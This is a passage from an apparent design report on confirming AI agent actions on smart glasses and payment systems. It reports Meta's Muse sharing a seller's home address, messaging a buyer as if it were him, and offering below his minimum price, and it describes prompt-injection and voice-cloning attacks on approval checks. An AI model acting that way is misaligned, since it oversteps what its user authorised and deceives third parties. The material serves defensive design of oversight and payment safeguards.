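The rule depends on d, and the available measurements are discouraging. Felt, Ha and colleagues studied an early form of the problem in *Android Permissions* (2012), when Android phones showed a list of permissions before installing an app. They surveyed 308 users and observed another 25 in a laboratory. In both groups, only 17% paid attention to the list, and only 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant. The study is now mainly of historical interest, because later versions of Android ask about many permissions when the app needs them, rather than before people have used it.

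Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) calls users' declining attention to permission prompts "approval fatigue". The share of prompts that Claude Code users approved rose from 93% in March to 97% by August, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026). A high approval rate is weak evidence of inattention by itself, because most of the requests were probably harmless and should have been approved.

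Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. ITmedia's *「危険コマンド停止率、AIは89％、人間だと14％」 Claude Codeが「自動モード」をデフォルトにした理由* reports the results in Japanese. A research firm recruited 1,053 paid testers, who did coding work without knowing what the study measured. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed.

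Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) stopped the command. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

With d = 0.136, the question about the coffee is worth about 7 pence. Asking would be worthwhile only if the possible loss exceeded roughly £15, or £40 at the 5% rate.

These numbers may be too pessimistic. The testers worked in a test environment and had little to lose, and people may read more carefully when their own money is at stake. Anthropic also had a reason to publish unflattering figures about human review, since it was explaining why it wanted to replace much of that review.

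The Android and Claude Code studies all took place on screens. A spoken question might be harder to ignore than a dialog box, or a person carrying shopping might say yes just to end the interruption. No comparable measurement exists for smart glasses or earbuds, so the coding figures are a reason for caution but shouldn't be used as estimates of d for a wearable.

The fall from 17% to 5% affects the rule itself as well as its inputs, because the rule treats each question separately, while a needless question also makes the wearer less likely to catch the next error. The value c therefore understates the harm of asking, and a designer should have the assistant ask somewhat less often than the formula suggests. Meta's executives told Axios that they considered this risk when deciding not to have Muse ask about every small action. Anthropic says much the same about Duet and expects to keep adjusting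 how often Duet asks.

### Letting a second model approve

In Claude Code's auto mode, Anthropic uses a classifier model to handle most approval requests. Each tool call must pass the user's permission rules before it reaches the classifier, which blocks actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed at resources outside the user's environment. After a block, Claude looks for a safer way to do the task or asks the user. If it can't make progress after three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it goes back to asking for manual approval.

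When Claude Code's auto mode launched in March, its classifier didn't see the results that tools returned, according to The Decoder's *Claude Code's new Auto Mode tries to balance safety and speed*. This was meant to keep injected instructions away from the classifier. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on several plans on 14 August, and Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* now lists it as the normal starting mode in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code.

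In the experiment with 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the dangerous commands and missed 116. The testers stopped only six of the ones it missed, so adding human review of every command would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. At least for this kind of error, a tired human reviewer adds almost nothing to a reasonably good automatic check.

Auto mode's other results need more care:

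- Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of coding work. Auto mode missed 12% at first and 7% after Anthropic had improved it, on a second set of attacks that Anthropic couldn't see. Apollo designed these attacks to find weaknesses, so 7% is not the miss rate in everyday use.
- Trajectory Labs ran 720 prompt-injection attacks against Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with a comparable automatic review, fell for 5.83%. But the test mostly measured the underlying models, so it doesn't show how much auto mode contributed.
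- Anthropic also re-examined real sessions from May and June that its safety monitoring had flagged. Serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users chose their own mode, however, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

The classifier also sometimes blocks harmless actions, which causes delays. Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-risk changes, such as those to systems that customers depend on.

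These results support automatic approval in coding, but they apply only partly to wearables. The classifier is good at detecting plainly destructive commands. But an order for the wrong packet of coffee looks like any other order, and a classifier given only the request and the proposed purchase can't detect that the camera misread the label. In such cases, the wearer may be the only one who can compare the order with the packet.

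### Approving steps, plans and classes of action

A system can ask before each step, ask once about a plan, get standing permission for a class of actions, or act first and let the wearer review the result.

Approving each step gives the wearer the most precise control but quickly becomes impractical. In the VisionClaw field study, asking before every tool execution would have meant around 32 requests per person per day, most of them for routine operations within a search or a note. Asking only about external actions would reduce the number considerably.

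Approving a plan takes one question and shows the wearer what the whole task involves. In its manual mode, Anthropic's browser agent asks the user to approve a plan that names the websites it may use. People also seem to think harder about plans. ITmedia reports that Claude Code users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. Users may reject a safe plan because they prefer a different approach, so the 39% is not the share of errors they caught.

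The assistant writes a plan before it knows the final price, the recipient or the exact text, so a wearer who approves "find a birthday present and order it" has approved an order without seeing it. On glasses without a display, the wearer also has to remember the plan to notice when the assistant departs from it. A sensible compromise is for the wearer to approve the plan at the start and for the assistant to ask again before any step that can't be undone.

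A standing permission lets the assistant repeat an action without asking each time, such as telling one family member when the wearer leaves work. How well this works depends largely on how the system defines which actions the permission covers. ChatGPT's approval cards can offer "Allow low-risk actions", which OpenAI describes as permission for future low-risk actions with the same connected account. This avoids many pointless questions, but the user has to trust OpenAI's judgement of what is low-risk. A permission can also cover much more than the user realises. For example, Claude Code users can write a rule that allows any command starting with "python", which in practice lets the agent run arbitrary code. Claude Code's auto mode suspends such rules because they would bypass its classifier.

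Review after the fact suits actions that the wearer can still reverse. It avoids an interruption and lets the wearer check the result later on a phone, where small print is readable. A receipt note like those in the VisionClaw study is a good candidate, but only if the wearer checks it before throwing the receipt away. If a message has already disclosed an address, reviewing it can at most help prevent another disclosure.

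### Muse's approval settings

Muse combines several of these methods. Purchases always need approval. For other tasks, Meta lets the user decide whether Muse may act without asking each time and how long that permission lasts. Axios reported that a permission can apply to one task, one service, one transaction or a period of time.

Starry Hope's *Meta Muse on Omarchy Linux as a Web App* (2026), a hands-on guide from a hobby site, describes Muse's approval settings as they were in October. Connected apps and websites have separate defaults, and both start on "Ask for some actions". For connected apps, this means Muse asks before actions that may share the user's information or make important changes. The stricter choice, "Always ask", requires approval before any action.

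When Muse does ask, its card can offer up to five answers, though each card shows only some of them:

| Answer | What it permits |
|---|---|
| Allow once | This action, this time |
| Allow for this task | This type of action until the task ends |
| Allow for this site | This type of action on the same website in future |
| Always allow | This type of action with the same connected app in future |
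| Deny | Nothing this time, though Muse may ask again |

One approval can cover more than the card suggests. When Starry Hope gave Muse a research question, the card asked for web access "Starting with" one named site, but pressing Allow covered every site Muse went on to visit. This is probably acceptable for reading public pages. In another test, Starry Hope refused access to a page, and Muse asked whether to try again differently. The guide warns that Muse may propose another route to the same page after a refusal, so the user should read the next suggestion too.

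"Always allow" is the riskiest of the five answers because a user can give it in a second and it applies to situations nobody has thought of.

### The Marketplace case

In late September, Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, let Meta's Muse manage his Facebook Marketplace listings. According to his posts and screenshots, Muse agreed a low price for a keyboard, gave the buyer Robb's address and arranged a pickup. Mint reports that the buyer was due between 8 and 10 pm. *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* (Constantin, 2026) gives the rest of the timeline, taken from Muse's message to Robb. The buyer arrived at about 9:15 and sent several messages. At 9:27, Muse replied "Yep I'm here!" from Robb's account, though he wasn't available. The buyer left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating.

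Robb says Muse didn't ask him about the sale before the buyer turned up. David Singleton, who works on Muse at Meta, replied that in similar reports the company had consistently found that Muse followed direct instructions and "correctly asked for permission". He was describing earlier cases and said Meta would investigate this one. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, rightly pointed out that the screenshots could not show whether Muse had overstepped a permission or used one it already had.

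Three weeks later, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times explained part of what had happened. Robb had learned that the disclosure resulted from "always allow" permissions he had given when he first let Muse into his Marketplace profile, which included his pickup address. He had assumed that Muse would still check with him before sharing the address or accepting an offer. If this is right, both sides may have been telling the truth, because Muse had asked for permission once, when Robb connected it, and didn't ask again before giving a stranger his address.

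Meta doesn't appear to have published any findings, so this explanation rests on Robb's account. Muse's apology to Robb is weak evidence, as is the apology Yue got from her agent. In a separate dispute over whether Muse had read a columnist's private messages, Singleton himself said the AI had given the columnist an incorrect explanation.

Mint describes the problem as a gap between task-level permission, which covers a whole errand, and action-level approval, which covers a single operation within it. Robb had given Muse the task of selling a keyboard, but he hadn't approved the price, the buyer or the visit. An agent that needed approval for every reply to a buyer would be useless for selling, so some task-level permission is unavoidable. But a system that classifies actions by tool treats replying "yes, it's still available" and replying with a home address as the same type of action,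 even though their consequences put them at opposite ends of the table.

Muse's settings seem to allow this mistake. The rule about purchases doesn't help a seller, although accepting an offer also commits the user to a deal. The default setting should make Muse ask before it shares personal information, but "always allow" is meant to remove such questions for a connected app. Robb gave that permission before there was a buyer or a pickup to consider. Meta's launch announcement (2026) listed negotiation among the things Muse can do for people, and gave sending an email as an example of a sensitive action that Muse checks with the user first. A message that tells a stranger where someone lives is surely at least as sensitive as an ordinary email.

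According to the report, Muse also apparently suggested that Robb would accept $100 less than the minimum he had set for another item. Meta acknowledged the agent's error and made no further comment. This failure was different because Robb had already stated a clear limit, so the agent didn't need to ask him. Software outside the model could have compared the offer with his minimum and blocked the reply.

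The case didn't involve glasses, but the same thing could have happened if Robb had used them to start the sale by voice while walking down the street. A standing permission in his account would presumably apply whichever device he used, and he would have had even less chance of seeing the messages as they went out.

A narrower standing permission would have let Muse answer questions about the keyboard and negotiate above the minimum price, but required it to ask Robb before giving out an address or agreeing a time. Robb later set part of this limit himself, when he told Muse never to agree to a pickup without checking with him. Like Yue's instruction to OpenClaw, this was only a message in a chat, but Sentinel could enforce the same rule as a permission setting.

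## What makes a confirmation valid on a device with little or no screen

If Muse had asked Robb before it gave out his address, the question would have helped only if his answer was a real decision about sharing that address with that buyer. Even an accurately recorded "yes" can be invalid. A valid confirmation meets five conditions: the wearer knows what will happen, the response is deliberate, it comes from the right person, it applies to the exact action that follows, and it is recent.

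Each condition can fail while the other four hold:

- The wearer doesn't know what will happen. The assistant asks "Shall I order the coffee?", and the wearer agrees without having heard that the order is for ten packets.
- The response isn't deliberate. The assistant reads out every detail of an order, and the wearer, who is still thinking about it, pushes the glasses up and brushes the touchpad.
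- The wrong person answers. A friend who has borrowed the glasses listens to the details and deliberately approves a message from the owner's account.
- The approval doesn't match the action. The wearer approves a £12 ticket, the seller raises the price to £19 a second later, and the assistant buys it anyway.
- The approval is stale. The wearer agrees to unlock the front door for a courier, but the glasses lose their connection, and the same command runs forty minutes later.

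Software can handle the last two conditions almost entirely by itself. The authorisation gate stores the proposed tool call A, including its recipient and amount, and computes a digest H(A), a short code that changes if any field changes. When the wearer approves at time t, the gate attaches the approval to that digest. Before it runs a call A′, it checks that

H(A′) = H(A) and now − t ≤ Δ

where Δ is the longest delay the designer will accept. The gate then cancels the approval so that nothing can use it twice. The £19 ticket fails the first test and the late unlocking fails the second. A door might need a Δ of ten seconds, while an unchanged email draft could reasonably wait an hour. Like Progent's rules, this method needs a call with separate fields. With a free-text request, the digest could match while the price was still open.

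The other three conditions are harder to verify because the device can only infer from its sensors what the wearer understood, what they meant and who they are.

### The Amazon Echo case

In May 2018, the television station KIRO 7 reported that an Amazon Echo, a smart speaker with the voice assistant Alexa, had recorded a Portland couple talking at home about hardwood floors and sent the recording to one of the husband's employees in Seattle.

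Amazon (2018) explained the sequence in a letter to two US senators. A word in the conversation sounded like Alexa's wake word, so Alexa started listening. It interpreted the next part of the conversation as a request to send a message and asked "To whom?" It then matched more of the conversation to a name in the contact list, asked whether that name was right, and interpreted another remark as "right".

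In the same letter, Amazon says such events are "exceedingly rare" because Alexa confirms important actions, such as sending a message. Amazon knew of fewer than ten complaints about Alexa mistaking a conversation for a request to send a message. But by Amazon's own account, the confirmation step ran in this case and the message passed it. According to GigaLaw's *Senators Question Amazon About Echo-Recording Incident*, the senators had already expressed concern that the speaker "performed precisely how it was designed".

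Two of the five conditions clearly failed, because the couple didn't know a message was about to go out and nobody meant to approve one. The other three may well have held. The voices presumably belonged to the household, so the reply might have passed even a good voice check. The message went to the contact Alexa had named, and the reply was only moments old.

A spoken question can't inform a user who doesn't hear it. The wife told KIRO 7 that the speaker gave no audible warning before it sent the recording. This contradicts Amazon's account unless Alexa asked its questions where she couldn't hear them, which is possible because the family had Amazon devices in every room.

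Amazon told KIRO 7 that the string of events was unlikely, but Alexa handles billions of requests a month. If each of the four misunderstandings had an independent one-in-a-hundred chance, the whole chain would occur once in 100 million opportunities, or twenty times in two billion. These odds are invented, and assuming independence makes the chain seem rarer than it is. Alexa reopens the audio stream when a request takes several steps, so the replies needed no wake word, and the conversation that triggered the request could also supply the answers. A second question adds little protection if the same microphone picks up the answer in the same noise. Asking for a tap, or for a phrase that people rarely use in conversation, would make the check more independent.

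### Comparing the ways to respond

The table compares seven ways to approve an action on smart glasses. The entries are judgements, not test results. The wrist band detects finger movements from muscle signals.

| Response | Knows what will happen | Deliberate | Right person | Exact action | Recent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | Hears it once, but can ask questions | Weak for "yes", better for an unusual phrase | Weak, as anyone nearby can speak | Good if the phrase names the action | Good if listening stops after a few seconds |
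| Nod | Hears it once | Weak during a conversation | Whoever has the glasses on | Weak if two questions are open | Good |
| Touch on the frame | Hears it once, could swipe for details | Fairly good, apart from slips | Usually whoever has the glasses on | Weak if a tap has other uses | Good |
| Hand gesture | Hears it once | Fairly good if the wearer must hold it | Weak if the camera sees other hands | Good if each option has its own gesture | Good |
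| Wrist band | Hears it once, or reads a display | Fairly good, but everyday movements may interfere | Whoever has the band on | Good with a display | Good |
| Gaze | Needs a display | Weak, as people also look in order to read | Whoever has the glasses on | Good if the targets are far apart | Good |
| Phone | Can read everything, twice | Good, apart from habitual taps | Good with a fingerprint or face check | Good if the screen shows the stored call | Depends on how soon the wearer looks |

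No input method on the glasses performs well on all five conditions. Combining two methods helps only if they fail for different reasons. A wearer chatting with a friend might both nod and say "yes" without meaning to confirm the action, but probably wouldn't tap the frame.

*Sensible Agent* (Lee, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of how a system can choose the way its wearer replies. It describes a Google prototype that offers help unasked through a headset. When the wearer pauses or looks at something for a while, the system sends a camera frame to GPT-4o, and a sound classifier estimates the noise level. The researchers entered some facts, such as the wearer's urgency, by hand. GPT-4o then picks a suggestion, its format (a choice of options, a yes-or-no question or an icon) and whether to show it, speak it or both.

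Another component then enables the reply methods that suit the situation and how the system presented the suggestion. It turns off voice input in a noisy public place. It turns off gaze input if the system only spoke the suggestion, because the user has nothing to look at.

Sensible Agent also has rules for telling a reply from a stray movement. A spoken reply must match a short list of words, with a speech recognition confidence of at least 0.7. A nod counts if the head changes direction three or four times within a set time. The wearer must hold a hand gesture for one second or look at an option for 3.5 seconds, with gaze inferred from the direction of the head. These rules are meant to show that a reply is deliberate, but an energetic nod to a friend might still pass, and none establishes who is responding.

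Ten Google employees compared the Sensible Agent prototype with a voice-controlled assistant in everyday scenarios such as reading a menu, shopping and cooking. An experimenter triggered each system at the right moment. On a 100-point scale, participants rated mental demand at 21.1 for Sensible Agent and 65.0 for the voice assistant, and effort at 20.3 and 67.2 respectively. They also preferred Sensible Agent, by 6.0 to 3.8 on a 7-point scale, although it took longer (28.5 seconds against 16.4). The difference in usability scores was not significant. Lee and colleagues call the results preliminary and did not correct for multiple comparisons.

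In *Sensible Agent*, Google's summary of the work, Du and Lee (2025) take the preference as a sign that the extra time was acceptable. That seems fair for this study, which tested only suggestions, such as recommending a dish or reading out a shopping list. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that none of the scenarios had high stakes. A mistaken yes led to a few seconds of unwanted information, so it made sense to minimise effort. With a purchase, a little effort is useful because it helps to separate a decision from a reflex. In an earlier workshop, three of twelve participants proposed responses built into what the wearer was already doing, such as carrying on with a task to accept a suggestion. This might work for the next step of a recipe, but it would be a very poor way to approve a payment.

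Some of the findings should still carry over to confirmations. Six of the ten participants switched to voice or head movements when their hands were full. Five found that gaze input interfered with reading, and some of them looked away to avoid selecting something. Three wanted a sign that the device had registered their reply.

In *Inputs*, its guidance for developers of Android glasses apps, Google recommends immediate feedback after each gesture, which on audio glasses means a distinct sound. It also tells developers to allow for slips, support undo and warn users before important actions. The initial focus should be on the option that would do less harm if the user picked it by mistake. Google's example is accepting a call, presumably because the user can hang up. For a purchase, the same rule would put the initial focus on cancelling.

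This is sensible advice, but it leaves developers to decide which actions are important and how firm an approval should be. With the standard controls, a tap on the touchpad can play, pause or confirm, so a wearer who taps to pause music just as a question arrives could approve the action by accident. An app could reduce this risk by ignoring taps until it has finished the question, or by asking for a less common gesture.

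Two related Google pages cover other parts of consent. *AI in your app* recommends an explicit trigger, such as a physical gesture, for switching on sensors, but this recommendation doesn't cover external actions. *AI patterns* says users should be able to interrupt an agent by touch, gesture or speech.

### Making the question match the action

The wearer approves a description of an action, but the software carries out a tool call, which may not match that description. Digital signatures have a similar problem, because the document a person sees may differ from the data they sign. The requirement that the two match is called "what you see is what you sign".

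In *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*, Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues call the phrase "what you see is what you sign" (WYSIWYS) "intrinsically wrong", because a signer sees only one possible representation of a document, never its bits. In *Robust WYSIWYS*, Josang and Alfayyadh point out that signatures depend on the integrity of the platform as well as on the cryptography, and that the signer may not control that platform. Both concerns apply to glasses, where the representation is one spoken sentence and the platform includes a phone and servers run by someone else.

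The equivalent for glasses would be "what you hear is what you approve". To get close to this, the gate should fill in a fixed sentence from the fields of the stored call. If the assistant's model writes the sentence, an injected instruction could make it describe a £50 order as a £5 one, and the digest would still match because the call hasn't changed. A fixed sentence prevents this, but the designer must choose which fields to read out, so the objection that a person gets only one representation still partly applies.

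Apple protects the user's response with what it calls secure intent. Apple's *Secure intent and connections to the Secure Enclave* describes a physical link from a button to the Secure Enclave, a protected processor separate from the main one. On an iPhone with Face ID, the user double-presses the side button to approve an Apple Pay transaction. Apple designed the link so that even software with full control of the operating system can't fake the press. The Apple Watch and the Vision Pro headset also have this link.

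The button press in secure intent is strong evidence that somebody physically responded, and Face ID or a fingerprint adds evidence of who it was. The press alone can't establish that the description on the screen was accurate, which is the separate problem that "what you see is what you sign" addresses.

Most glasses would have trouble copying this design, because the button is on the frame while a phone or server prepares the action. Apple has had a similar difficulty with wireless accessories. Daring Fireball's *‘Secure Intent’ on Apple Devices* (2021) pointed out that a wireless keyboard's fingerprint sensor has no physical link to the Secure Enclave in the Mac. Glasses would need their own protected hardware to sign each press, so that the phone can't forge a press. A watch might be simpler. An Apple Watch can already approve purchases on a paired Mac with a double-click of its side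 button, and a watch could do the same for glasses.

### What a spoken approval can guarantee

Speech has no equivalent of the wired button, because a microphone picks up whatever sound reaches it. A maker could wire the microphone to a protected processor that recognises a few phrases, which would stop compromised software from faking a reply. But the processor would still accept the right phrase from a bystander or a loudspeaker.

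Asking the wearer to repeat a random word would add more protection. The device could say, into the wearer's ear only, "To approve, say 'harbour'", and choose a new word each time. A stray "yes" or an old recording would then fail, and a person who couldn't hear the prompt wouldn't know what to say. The word would also tie the answer to the question just asked. This protection is weaker on glasses with open speakers, which people nearby may overhear, and it fails if an attacker controls the software that chooses the word.

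A random word doesn't identify the speaker, so a system can add speaker verification, which compares a voice with a stored sample and accepts it if the two are similar enough. A cloned voice can pass this check. In *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used three systems to clone the voices of 50 Mandarin speakers. They set their verification model to accept only 0.01% of ordinary impostors, but it accepted between 43% and 83% of the cloned speech, depending on the cloning system. The abstract refers to commercial verification systems, but the experiment used a research model, so the rates may not hold for any particular product.

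A second check can look for signs that the speech is synthetic. The usual measure is the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the setting where a detector accepts fake speech as often as it rejects real speech. Hong and colleagues' detector had an equal error rate of 0.83% on cloning systems it had trained on and 24.84% on a small set that included speech from eight other systems. Background noise, a concern for devices used in the street, raised the 0.83% to 16.24%, though training with noisy examples lowered it to 2.55%.

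Optimising the speaker check and the spoof check together helps against some voice-cloning methods but hardly at all against others. *Joint Optimization of Speaker and Spoof Detectors for Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification* (2025) reports error rates from about 1% to 24%, with both extremes coming from systems that imitate a voice without having trained on it. An average error rate is therefore a poor guide to how the checks will perform against a new cloning system.

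An assistant's own model may not recognise the device's owner either. Savelyeva, Perunova and colleagues (2026), in *Large Audio Language Models for Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification*, found that general audio-language models did little better than chance at this task. Training them for it closed the gap with conventional systems, though those systems still lead in some respects.

There are also reasons to keep considering voice checks. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) describes a public challenge in which cloned speech significantly compromised the baseline systems, but the entrants' systems did substantially better. The International Telecommunication Union still sees speaker recognition as a way to reduce fraud, and published a recommendation on it in March 2026, *Telebiometric authentication using speaker recognition*.

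On this evidence, a voice check is probably useful against a bystander who speaks at the wrong moment, but it shouldn't be the only protection against an attacker who targets a particular person. Voiceprint payments have to deal with targeted attacks. None of these studies tested glasses or earbuds, where a microphone close to the mouth might make the check more accurate and traffic noise might make it less so.

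### Wording a spoken question

Suppose a wearer asks for a bag of coffee beans, but the shop only has ground coffee. A poor confirmation question would be "I found that coffee at a good price. Shall I go ahead?" It leaves out the quantity, the seller and the actual price, and doesn't mention that the coffee is ground. "Good price" also nudges the wearer towards agreeing, and the expected answer is a word that anyone nearby might say.

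A better version would be: "This is ground coffee, and you asked for beans. One 500-gram bag from Northgate Coffee costs £9.40, including delivery to your home. To order it, say 'buy ground coffee'. Otherwise I'll cancel."

The question starts with the difference from the request because the wearer most needs to catch that. Only a model can notice such a difference, and it may be wrong, so the gate should take the rest of the question from the stored order. The total includes delivery. The wearer has to name the product in the reply, so a casual "yeah" won't place the order, and silence cancels it. If an amount is easy to mishear, the device can also say the digits. Amazon's letter gives the example of Alexa setting a timer for 13 minutes instead of 30, and the same confusion could turn £13 into £30.

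This question takes around fifteen seconds to say at an ordinary pace, so the wearer is likely to develop approval fatigue if the assistant asks it often. If the seller and address have not changed since the last order, the assistant should give them only when the wearer asks.

### Wearers who cannot see, speak or gesture

Lee and colleagues designed Sensible Agent mainly for temporary limits, such as full hands or a loud room. Waiting for a better moment doesn't help when the limit is a permanent disability. The five conditions should stay the same for every wearer, but the way to meet them has to vary from person to person.

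A blind wearer who relies on the camera to read a label may have no independent way to notice a misread size. Repeating the model's reading aloud won't reveal the error, but a second photo or the shop's own product data might. If the confirmation is handed off to a phone, it has to work with the phone's screen reader. A deaf wearer needs the confirmation question as text, on the glasses or another device, with a vibration to signal it.

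A wearer who can't speak could give the same approval with a touchpad, a wrist band or an external switch. Recognisers handle some people's speech badly, and Amazon (2019) lists speech impairments among the differences that its training data has to cover. A high confidence threshold will reject these wearers' spoken confirmations more often, and a voice check may stop recognising someone whose illness changes their voice. Tremor can also make nods and held gestures harder to recognise.

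A good design would let wearers set up at least two ways to respond and adjust how long the device waits for an answer. A short time limit protects against stale approvals but excludes people who need longer to answer. The device can extend the limit if it checks the price and recipient again before acting. A carer's approval is valid only if the wearer has authorised the carer to answer for them, and the system should record it as the carer's decision.

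### The objection to using a phone

A phone does best in the table, but many people wear smart glasses so that they can leave the phone in their pocket. If they have to take it out to confirm every useful action, the glasses offer little benefit over opening an app on the phone, and are slower.

The objection is right about routine actions, most of which don't need a phone check. At the rate of use in the VisionClaw field study, sending every shopping and communication request to a phone would have meant about three checks a day, probably fewer because product searches need no approval. The study's users wanted a screen check for purchases and important emails, but someone who replies to messages through the glasses all day would find the checks much more annoying.

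Many of the checks can also wait until the wearer next looks at the phone. Until then, the assistant can leave an item in the cart or an email in drafts. The phone then has to show the current price and recipient, because these may have changed. A notification that reads only "Approve request?" would make little use of the phone's screen.

A phone also provides only a partly independent check. In VisionClaw, the phone relays both the camera images and the tool calls, so malicious software on it might be able to alter both the order and its description. Protected hardware on the phone or a watch reduces that risk but doesn't remove it.

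Some actions can't wait for the wearer to confirm them on a phone, such as unlocking the front door for a visitor when the phone is upstairs. If the wearer can see who is outside, a deliberate press on the frame may be enough, provided the device has first said which door it will unlock. If the wearer can't see the visitor, the assistant should leave the door locked.

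## How payments are authorised: spending limits, signed mandates and identity checks

A press on the frame may be enough to open the wearer's own front door, because the lock only has to accept commands from the glasses. With a payment, a shop and a bank also have to accept the transaction, and neither saw the wearer approve it. Both need to know who is paying, what that person agreed to, and whether the charge matches the agreement.

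Answering one of these questions does little to answer the others. A fingerprint can establish that the account holder is present, but not which order they meant to approve. A signed order for a €40 jacket records an agreement, but the shop could still try to charge €400. Even if the charge is exactly €40, a friend who borrowed the glasses could have placed the order.

Online payments mostly assume that the shopper has personally seen the order and clicked "buy". Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for signing in, points out that with AI agents, the user may consent well before the payment and through an interface nobody can see. Banks and regulators will still ask what the user authorised and whether the payment stayed within it.

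### The Agent Payments Protocol

Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 as a shared way for agents, shops and banks to answer these questions. It donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance on 28 April 2026, according to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* (2026). Version 0.2 accompanied the donation, and FIDO working groups are now developing it into a standard.

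AP2's specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, divides a purchase among five roles. The shopping agent finds the product and builds the order, and the merchant fulfils it. A credential provider, such as a digital wallet, holds the payment details, and the merchant's payment processor handles the charge. The trusted surface is the interface where the user sees what is about to happen and approves it. One company may fill several roles. A language model may take part in any role except the trusted surface, and all checks must run in deterministic code.

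AP2 is this strict because its *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, and therefore treats every agent as a potential attacker. The same reasoning is the argument for an authorisation gate, and AP2 extends it to other companies by having the merchant and the credential provider each run their own check, outside the agent's control.

The parties to a payment check mandates, which are signed records of what a person has authorised. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant. A payment mandate covers the money and goes to the credential provider, the payment processor and, where there is one, the card network. A closed mandate of either type applies to one finished order, while an open one sets limits within which the agent may choose an order later.

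### A purchase with the wearer present

The sample data in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes a pair of women's trainers, size 9, for $199. Suppose a wearer sees these trainers on a passer-by and asks the glasses to buy them. AP2's *Flow Examples* sets out what would happen next:

1. The shopping agent finds the trainers and fills a cart. The merchant signs the finished order, including the product, the price and the return policy.
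2. The agent picks one of the wearer's cards from the credential provider's list and drafts a checkout mandate and a payment mandate. Both include a hash (another word for a digest) of the signed order.
3. The trusted surface shows the wearer both drafts, authenticates the wearer, for instance by fingerprint, and signs the mandates.
4. The credential provider checks the payment mandate and issues a payment token for this purchase alone.
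5. The merchant compares the checkout mandate with the current cart. The payment processor then checks that the payment mandate refers to the same order and takes the payment.

The merchant and the processor sign receipts at the end. If the order changes to $249 after the wearer has approved it, the hash no longer matches and the merchant has to refuse the mandate. A dishonest merchant could skip that check, but the payment mandate still gives $199 as the amount, and the credential provider and the processor both have a copy.

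The fingerprint therefore deals with identity, the signed mandates with agreement, and the hash with the match. This may not add much for someone holding a phone. The specification notes that an ordinary online checkout can often replace this flow, since the user approves the finished order anyway. The mandates are more useful when the user is elsewhere when the payment is made.

### A purchase the agent makes alone

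A wearer might also say "buy these shoes for me when the price drops below $100", which is one of AP2's examples. Nobody can sign the finished order because it doesn't exist yet. The agent has to repeat back its interpretation of the request, and the wearer approves it and authenticates before leaving the session. The trusted surface then signs two open mandates.

In the sample data, the open mandates allow one pair of the trainers, from one named merchant, for at most $200, and expire after an hour. They include the agent's public key, so a thief who copied them couldn't use them without the matching private key. When the agent finds the trainers at $199, it signs the closed mandates itself and sends them with the open ones. The merchant checks that the open mandates allow the item and the shop, and the credential provider checks the amount and the payee.

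| Mandate | Main contents | Who signs | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open checkout | Acceptable items and quantities, permitted merchants, the agent's key | The user, or the agent's provider for the user | Merchant |
| Open payment | Limits on amount, payee, card, date and repetition, and the agent's key | The user, or the agent's provider for the user | Credential provider, network, processor |
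| Closed checkout | The merchant's signed order and its hash | As above if the user is present, otherwise the agent | Merchant |
| Closed payment | Exact amount, payee, card and the hash of the order | As above if the user is present, otherwise the agent | Credential provider, network, processor |

The limits on items are strict. If a mandate asks for one pair of shoes, red or blue, and one pair of socks, an order fails if it includes both pairs of shoes or leaves out the socks. An agent following an injected instruction therefore couldn't add an extra item.

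The $200 maximum applies to each payment, so an agent that used the same mandate for two orders at once could spend $398. AP2 forbids this, but the rule mainly binds the shopping agent, which the protocol treats as untrusted. The part of the agent that signs mandates therefore has to be separate from the language model and refuse a second order until it has a receipt showing that the first was rejected. Credential providers, networks and processors may reject overlapping mandates but don't have to. Requiring the credential provider to reject them would be safer, since that provider handles every payment request for the card.

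The documentation is also inconsistent about the unit for the maximum amount. It defines the amount as a whole number of cents, and the sample mandate uses 20000 for $200, but the example beside the definition is 100.50, which only makes sense in dollars. Two companies that read the field differently would disagree about a wearer's spending limit by a factor of 100.

A more basic difficulty is that many requests don't fit the available fields. In another of AP2's examples, a user asks for two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. The fields can hold the quantity and the price, but not "close to the main stage". The agent could list acceptable tickets by product code, but the codes may not exist before the sale opens. Developers can define new kinds of limit if they also supply an exact method for checking them. Until somebody does that for seating, the language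 model alone decides what counts as close. The VisionClaw wearer who wanted a product if the reviews "look good" likewise depends on the model's judgement alone.

If the limits don't settle whether an order is authorised, the merchant or the credential provider can return an error that brings the user back to approve the finished order. This is probably the most useful feature of the flow for a wearable, because the agent can search while the wearer is out walking, and a doubtful order can wait until the wearer next looks at a phone.

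Open mandates, a form of standing permission, can last much longer than an hour; one available limit allows twelve monthly payments. AP2's *Implementation Considerations* recommends that shopping agents let users manage their active mandates, keep those mandates short-lived and notify users of purchases, even those the agent makes alone. A list of active permissions might also have helped Robb when he let Muse sell his keyboard.

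### What a signature cannot prove

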